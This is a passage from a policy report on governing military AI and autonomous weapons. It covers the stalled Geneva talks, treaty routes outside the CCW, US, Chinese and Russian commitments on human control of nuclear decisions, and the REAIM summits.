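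The opposition has changed more than the majority has. India voted against the 2023 resolution in both rounds but was not among the five opponents in October 2026. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2026. It also fought to keep a negotiating mandate out of the 2024 text, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). American governments were willing to support discussion but stopped supporting the resolutions as they came closer to a treaty.

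China's position is less clear. In a position paper for the 2016 review conference, it supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers. Its 2022 paper then defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that almost none would qualify. China abstained in the First Committee in 2023, according to the UN record of that vote, and again in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, describes its position as calculated ambiguity and writes that China says it favours a binding instrument once "conditions have matured".

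In November The Guardian counted China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. All of this is consistent with China being willing to sign a short ban on weapons nobody wants to build, but in no hurry to do so. As long as Russia objects, China can appear open-minded without having to accept or refuse a particular text.

### How others got around the veto

The Cyprus Mail reported that some observers and former military officials now want a process outside the convention. Governments have used such a process twice, for land mines and for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

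In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The others refused, and it withdrew. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

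The cluster-munition treaty followed a similar course. After a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway began its own process within three months, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Britain had hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave them all up during the Dublin talks. To win the support of American allies, the drafters let members keep fighting alongside countries that use these weapons.

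The Guardian's report contrasts such successes with the CCW, which it says has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years. The CCW did adopt a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but that protocol does not ban any weapon.

Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru know this route well, having belonged to the small group that led the cluster-munition process. The first four were also among the seven governments that proposed binding negotiations in 2026. None of the five would have to leave the CCW to start a similar process, since its talks on mines and cluster munitions continued while governments negotiated the separate treaties.

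The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The CCW parties have also spent years in talks under a consensus rule, but the experts' September text is much less than a complete treaty.

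### Would a treaty without the main producers be worth having?

A treaty written this way would probably begin without the United States, Russia, China and Israel, four of the states most capable of building autonomous weapons. Supporters can point to what the mine ban achieved without the first three. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, though the end of several wars also contributed. Some non-members also changed their behaviour. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, and in 2016 its last maker of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped producing them after orders fell and political resistance to exports grew.

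The war in Ukraine is evidence for the other side. Russia has laid mines there on an enormous scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave the mine treaty after keeping the ban for years. They cited the threat from Russia, which is outside the treaty and which they feared might invade.

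The comparison with landmines also makes autonomous weapons look easier to ban than they are. By the 1990s anti-personnel mines were of secondary importance to the great powers, whereas armed forces expect autonomous weapons to matter more every year. Mines are easy to recognise, and photographs of their victims did much to discredit them. After a drone strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so a treaty's members would find it harder to shame a state that did not join.

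A partial treaty would not have to rely on shame alone, because it could forbid members to sell or supply the banned weapons. Armed groups and smaller armies mostly buy or copy what others make. If a hundred governments controlled exports and prosecuted illegal sales, such weapons would spread more slowly, even if a few large producers stayed outside the treaty. Members could also write stricter rules than consensus allows, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

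Russia's conduct in November is indirect evidence about the value of such a text. A CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia could have let the others write one and declined to join. Instead it spent the last night of the conference removing words from a mandate for talks. It may expect that a treaty would make autonomous weapons harder to buy, sell and defend in public, even for countries that never sign. This evidence is modest because there are other possible explanations, such as a general dislike of new limits or a wish to make trouble for Europeans during the war.

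The value of a partial treaty depends mostly on the harm it is meant to prevent. It could reduce the number of civilians killed by widely sold autonomous weapons, and the mine ban suggests that it could do so even if the countries with the largest armies don't join. It would do almost nothing about a clash between American and Chinese drones near Taiwan, since neither country would be bound by it. It could even leave a European member that borders Russia holding back while Russia races to develop autonomous weapons. Such a country might refuse to join, or join and then leave when the threat grows.

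A separate treaty could also give Russia and the United States an excuse to abandon the CCW talks, but three years after cluster munitions were banned by treaty, the large producers were still in the CCW and proposing a partial protocol of their own. For governments that want binding rules, preparing a process outside the CCW before 2028 may be the only way to ensure that the states that can veto its decisions lose something if the talks fail.

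## What have the nuclear powers agreed about human control?

A treaty on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China refused to join would not affect the three largest nuclear arsenals. These governments have preferred to address nuclear weapons through national policies and summit statements. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and the United States and China endorsed a narrower version in 2024. In 2026 the two countries agreed to start government talks on AI, and a senior American official said that their presidents wanted people involved in military decisions. These commitments are not legally binding, and Russia has not joined any of them.

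| Date | Governments | What they agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "Human control and involvement" in actions critical to nuclear decisions | National policies and a joint conference paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment in two separate summit accounts |
| May 2026 | United States, China | Government talks on AI | Announcements by each side |
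| September 2026 | United States, China | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Two separate lists of summit outcomes |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes | A television interview with the US treasury secretary; no written text |
| November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | A joint declaration that does not cover AI |

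### The pledges of 2022

In June 2022 the British defence ministry promised to ensure that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". That summer Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration repeated most of this wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and applied it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

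The word "informing" makes the pledge broad. Before a president orders a launch, satellites detect heat, officers judge whether it comes from a missile, and advisers set out possible responses. All of this informs the decision. A system that sent an alarm straight to the president, with no officer checking it, would break the pledge if that check counts as a "critical" action. But the three governments did not list the critical actions, and each judges its own conduct.

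Any of them could also drop the policy. In December 2024 the US Congress declared in the annual defence law that AI should not weaken the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but attached no penalty.

### The Lima statement

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the US State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the same month for their first government talks on AI, and China agreed six months later. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, the two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, both affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. Unofficial exchanges between experts, such as those that Brookings held with Tsinghua University, had helped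 prepare for the agreement.

The Lima commitment is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. This probably made it easier to accept, since China keeps the details of its nuclear command secret and a promise about warning systems would have raised questions about how they work. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing, as neither had shown any wish to let software decide on a nuclear launch. The commitment's main value was as a principle, endorsed by both presidents, that officials could later quote and extend. On other military uses of AI, the leaders agreed only to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", without explaining what that required.

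Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, has proposed that other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, join the Lima consensus and that China and the United States work out detailed controls to build on it, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

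### From Beijing to Washington

The Geneva talks had no follow-up for two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a government dialogue, but it gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and the administration's lead official on China, said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. That aim concerns hackers and terrorists more than armed forces. AI Safety in China reported that Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. In July, however, Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details.

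Economic officials led the talks. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of trade consultations. The choice of negotiators may help explain why the summit's results on AI had so little to do with weapons.

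The visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Both lists include a further exchange by November and a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither government has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

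The two names reflect a disagreement about what Xi had accepted. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not say that China would use the term. Its own list of outcomes refers only to AI.

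The commitment to human control in September came from China, whose account of the meeting included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi making the same point at the White House. The passages on AI that news reports quote from the American fact sheet contain no equivalent. The Chinese sentence covers all AI and makes no specific commitment about weapons.

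Trump was less interested in limits. In May China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". In September Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and added that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks this confidence makes it easier for Trump to approve talks, but considers an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

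Xinhua reported that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This was the outcome most directly relevant to a clash at sea, but it did not mention AI.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at the time of the Asia-Pacific economic summit. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, after returning home, he told CNBC that the presidents had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also described the agreement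 as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The evidence for the understanding is this interview. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. China does not appear to have publicly confirmed Bessent's account.

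Bessent's account is plausible, because China had accepted in 2024 that humans should control nuclear use, and Xi had called for human control of AI in general two months earlier. But the White House had already announced an agreement with Xi, on the term "super intelligence", that Beijing declined to confirm. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into an agreement on military operations. Without a Chinese text, people outside the two delegations cannot tell what China accepted.

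The leaders had an opportunity to put the understanding in writing on 19 November, when they and Vladimir Putin agreed a joint declaration. All three governments published nearly identical versions, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The declaration's reported commitments concern nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. City News Service's summary of Xi's remarks at the meeting, *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, reports that he called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises but does not mention AI.

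The official AI dialogue was due to meet on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN, which counts the September talks between He and Bessent as the first session. But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would take place, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told him to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Neither government appears to have published results from the November session, so it is unclear whether officials discussed Bessent's understanding or tried to find wording for it that both sides could use.

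### What the words allow

Bessent's phrases differ in scope. If people must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, the rule covers an autonomous weapon's choice of target and would forbid weapons that both countries' forces want. If the rule applies only to "major" actions, it might forbid hardly any of them. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained which operations are major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

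The rule about launching a major operation is easy to keep, because governments usually start a campaign after days or weeks of meetings, and no armed force appears to leave that choice to software. The rule does not cover the thousands of individual strikes that may follow. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who switches on a ship's automatic defences in the morning is, in a sense, involved in whatever they shoot down that afternoon.

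In the spring of 2026, the United States planned to board a Chinese ship. CNN's sources traced the plan to a false report written with a chatbot. Boarding the ship would have complied with the Shenzhen understanding in each of Bessent's versions, because people took part at every stage. But the officers' involvement offered little protection while they believed the report.

The Lima commitment has a similar weakness. It rules out machines launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, but it lets software determine which satellite signals reach the duty officer, how certain a warning looks and which responses appear at the top of a president's list. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to answer a blip on a radar screen. A leader with so little time might accept the option that the software ranked first, and that would still be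 a human decision in the sense that Biden and Xi agreed.

The commitment does not specify which human must decide. A government that delegated the authority to submarine captains or regional commanders would still be leaving the decision to humans.

The table applies the different wordings to five uses of AI. For Shenzhen, it assumes that Bessent's narrower phrases describe the agreement correctly.

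| Use of AI | Western pledge, 2022 | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile without a human order | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A warning system reports an attack to the president, and no officer checks it | Ruled out if the check is "critical" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software ranks the possible strikes and the president picks one | Allowed if people help to prepare the options | Allowed | Allowed |
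| Software relays the president's launch order, and nobody confirms it | Ruled out if this step is "critical" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Autonomous drones attack an early-warning radar without human approval | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the meaning of "major" |

Only the Shenzhen understanding might cover the attack on the radar. A few drones would not count if "major" refers to the size of an operation, but they would if it refers to the possible consequences, such as a nuclear crisis. The two governments could remove the doubt by naming targets, such as early-warning radars and missile submarines, that only a person may decide to attack.

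### Russia and the vote at the United Nations

The United States, Britain, France and China have promised human control over nuclear use, but Russia has not. In the Geneva talks, Russia likewise wanted to let each state decide what form human control should take.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand", to send nuclear launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the final decision to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. That arrangement would satisfy the Lima wording. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is testing, would also satisfy it if a person orders the launch, even though the torpedo could then steer itself across an ocean for days. Russia could probably endorse the Lima commitment without changing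 its forces, so its reasons for staying out may be more political than technical.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It called on states with nuclear weapons to keep such systems under human control and oversight. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted in favour.

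Three of those opponents had made nearly the same promise in 2022, so they are very unlikely to have objected to the principle. They may have been unwilling to let states without nuclear weapons set standards for nuclear command, or to accept wording they had not negotiated among themselves. The Lima commitment suggests that they find it easier to make such a promise to a rival who makes it too.

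### Fewer limits on nuclear weapons

These promises do not restrict the weapons themselves, and the treaties that once did are disappearing. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed ceiling for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The treaty also provided for inspections and regular notifications, though Russia suspended its participation in these in 2023. Each side now depends more on its own intelligence to judge the other's forces, and armed forces increasingly use AI to analyse that intelligence.

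American officials want China to join a replacement treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030, Ozimek reports. China has refused three-way negotiations on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is still much smaller than the others. The three Western powers presented their pledge at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The next review conference, in May 2026, ended without consensus.

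The Shenzhen declaration did little to fill the gap. Its line on nuclear war repeats one that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 and that the five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after that endorsement and began hinting at nuclear use. According to The Korea Times, Putin acknowledged in Shenzhen that the new declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

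The three leaders did promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, although Croucher notes that it has no date, venue or agenda. That dialogue could take up Sun's proposal to extend the Lima consensus. Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Russia agreed, all five would have done so, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would still be outside the agreement. Restoring the word "informing" from the 2022 pledge would be harder, because the governments would have to discuss how their warning systems work.

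## Can one major power bring the others to agreement?

China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons two years after the United States, Britain and France pledged it on their own. If one great power can commit first and bring its rivals along, other limits on military AI might not have to wait for consensus in Geneva. The United States and China have both tried to lead since 2021, but neither has persuaded the other to endorse its text on military AI.

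### Ways to lead

The most demanding way for a major power to lead is to give something up without waiting for a promise in return, as President Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. It can also write the first draft of an agreement, choosing the definitions and exceptions that others argue over. It can gather a coalition of friendly governments and hope that outsiders will find it awkward to stay away. If it hosts the talks, it influences who is invited and what is on the agenda.

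A major power can also offer others something in return for joining. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American aid and assurances that its borders would be respected. Russia broke those assurances in 2014, so other governments are likely to be wary of giving up weapons in return for promises.

Some leaders have combined several methods. When the United States hosted the Washington naval conference in 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened it by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them unfinished. He then named the British and Japanese ships that should be scrapped too.

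Whether a rival follows depends on what it stands to gain. In the Stag Hunt, each state does best by matching its rival, so a state that visibly moves first can expect its rival to copy it. On the payoffs given earlier, the first state would get 3 from holding back and 1 from racing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second state would race whatever the first did, so a state that held back first would get 0.

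When the limits apply to software, a rival may not believe that the leader is holding back. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt the rival believes the leader with probability *s* and also holds back, and otherwise races. The leader's expected payoff is then 3*s* from holding back and 1 from racing, so holding back is better only if *s* is above 1/3. If the leader has other ways to protect itself, and would get 0.5 instead of 0 when it holds back and its rival races, the threshold falls to 1/5. A state that is already secure can therefore benefit from holding back first even when it doubts that others will believe it.

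### The American declaration

The United States began with a draft and a coalition. It presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and had a final text by November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) contains the text and a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

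The declaration has no legal force and contains ten measures. Among other things, states that endorse it should:

- take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI lawfully;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons;
- give each system a defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
- train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily;
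- be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off.

The remaining measures concern bias, care by staff, internal auditing and adoption of the principles by armed forces. The declaration covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons and intelligence tools, so it is much broader than the Geneva talks, but it bans nothing. The auditing measure requires only that a state's own defence staff can examine its systems. Steene and Jenks make clear that outsiders have no right to do so, and endorsing states promise to publish only "appropriate information" about what they have done.

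Several measures repeat American practice. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of the required oversight, and trace the measure on bias to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles. An early version also included human control over nuclear use, using the wording of the 2022 Western pledge, but the final text left it out.

The coalition grew quickly after Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Later that month Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47. By March 2024 it was 54, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At their first full meeting, the endorsing states planned three working groups,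 to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

Many members were American allies. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* lists Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the absentees. It quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who objected that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were not there. That is a fair criticism of the declaration as arms control. The declaration had more promise as a way to spread good testing and training among partners, because allied forces fight alongside each other and suffer from each other's faulty software.

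The effort did not survive the change of president; according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped in 2025. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026) still counted 54 other countries as supporters and proposed that Trump and Xi refresh the principles together. But the declaration's main commitment is to keep talking, so it loses much of its value when the country that wrote it stops calling meetings.

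### Directive 3000.09 and American credibility

American requests to other governments carry more weight if the United States visibly follows its own rules. Its main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them.

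The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and outsiders know little about how the Pentagon applies it. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, quoted a Pentagon statement that indicated no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The site reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review, as the deputy secretary may do "in cases of urgent military need". Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process covers, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Rivals therefore have little evidence that the directive has ever blocked a weapon.

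In 2026 the US administration set out to loosen its restraints on military AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", Just Security reported. It also requires companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an American AI company, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

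On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was partly meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

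Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, and the Pentagon has until 1 October 2027 to establish a pathway to it.

None of these steps clearly breaks the Political Declaration, because "appropriate" testing and oversight can be interpreted so broadly. A revised directive that kept the senior reviews and rigorous testing would still fit it, even if forces received weapons sooner. But if Beijing copied American restraint, it would be relying on a policy that the Pentagon now rewrites or reconfirms every 12 months. CNAS argues that an established policy lets American diplomats promote responsible behaviour without constraining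 American capabilities. A rival could see that lack of constraint as a reason to expect little from the policy.

The United States has also withdrawn from the wider diplomacy. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, saying the text could lead to centralised global control over the technology and American forces.

### China's proposals

China sets out its principles in papers submitted to international bodies and in initiatives open to every state. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent, keep weapons under human control and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The last principle would have constrained the United States most, because it was ahead. The paper is not legally binding, and China did not say which of its own systems it would change.

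President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It mainly concerns civilian AI but repeats the request for prudence in military uses. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. Washington had tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China the day before the announcement.

In July 2025 China followed with an action plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that most of the plan concerns cooperation through states and international organisations, especially with countries outside the rich world. It discusses the proposed organisation among efforts to govern civilian AI. China's proposal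 emphasised development, common standards and help for poorer countries, and gave the organisation no evident role in limiting weapons, so a state could join without accepting any restriction on its armed forces.

China's military plans are more ambitious than these texts suggest. The People's Liberation Army aims to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century, and Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", China's term for building AI into its forces. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but observers can't tell from a parade whether people or software would choose the targets. China also has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot compare its principles with the orders it gives its troops.

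In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University compares the American directive and declaration with the Chinese paper and initiative. He finds a shared concern for safety and ethics and thinks the two countries' positions are compatible in spirit. But he also writes that neither country is willing to make the first concession, and that both want to use AI to shift the military balance in their favour, not just preserve it. If he is right, more dialogue about principles would not remove the main obstacle.

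### Smaller states as hosts

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. The summits bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and each has ended with a document that governments may endorse.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
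| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No | No |

The first two totals come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by researchers at RSIS in Singapore. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 85 states attended the A Coruña summit and 35 endorsed its declaration that day. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since listed 45 endorsers in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan. India and Israel are not on the list.

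China declined the Seoul text mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. That wording also covered actions that inform such decisions. The Lima commitment, which Xi accepted two months later, did not cover those actions, and this difference may explain why he accepted it but not the Seoul text. China may also have preferred a promise made directly with the United States to one drafted by American allies. China did not endorse the Spanish document either, though it left out nuclear weapons, which suggests that the nuclear passage was not China's only objection to the Seoul text.

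The Trump administration's general dislike of international rules probably explains the American absence. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Michael Horowitz and Georgetown University's Lauren Kahn argue that the total was also smaller because governments unsure of their future relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

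The documents became more practical as support fell. In the Spanish text, published by REAIM, governments invite states to keep audit trails, report incidents, match testing to a system's risks and name an official responsible for military AI. Under the text, decision-support software should support human judgement, not replace it. The governments also encourage states to share their legal review methods, visit each other's centres of excellence and consider crisis-communication arrangements. These exchanges are all voluntary, and several are subject to national security.

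RSIS noted that the Spanish document omitted three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that the first summit had created. The omitted three were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS also found no sign of who would host a fourth summit.

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted their second resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

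The UN route reaches far more governments, but many have said little so far about military AI. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 member states sent the secretary-general their views on it, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Before the Spanish summit, Just Security predicted that if the Geneva experts did not receive a full negotiating mandate, governments would press for an autonomous weapons treaty through the General Assembly and would be unlikely to open a second formal process on military AI in general. The November conference gave the experts only a limited mandate, so the summits may remain the main place to discuss decision support and other uses that the weapons talks leave out.

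Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and to take over the training and advice that the American declaration once offered. This would help states that are buying military AI but lack the staff to test it, but it would not restrain the great powers.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. His government had concluded that the weapons were slow and hard to control, and that nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. Cheap biological weapons would also have been more useful to poorer states than to a superpower. So the United States would have lost little if another state had cheated.

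Other governments did agree to a ban after Nixon renounced biological weapons, though Britain had already proposed one in 1968, separate from any ban on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with both kinds of weapon at the same time, but dropped that condition in March 1971. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts that August, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's decision probably made this easier, because the United States was no longer asking others to give up something it intended to keep.

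The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that grew to tens of thousands of employees and worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have found it earlier.

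Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of these weapons and assumed that American work continued in secret. If so, the renunciation was real but failed to convince the people whose behaviour it might have changed. A government that announced it had removed autonomous attack software from its drones would face more suspicion, because it could reinstall the software in an afternoon.

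The case supports going first when a power can do without the weapon it gives up. A great power could promise today never to build a weapon that nobody can recall, or never to let software launch a nuclear missile, and lose almost nothing if its rival cheated. Giving up AI that finds targets for its commanders would be harder.

### Two rivals write the Non-Proliferation Treaty

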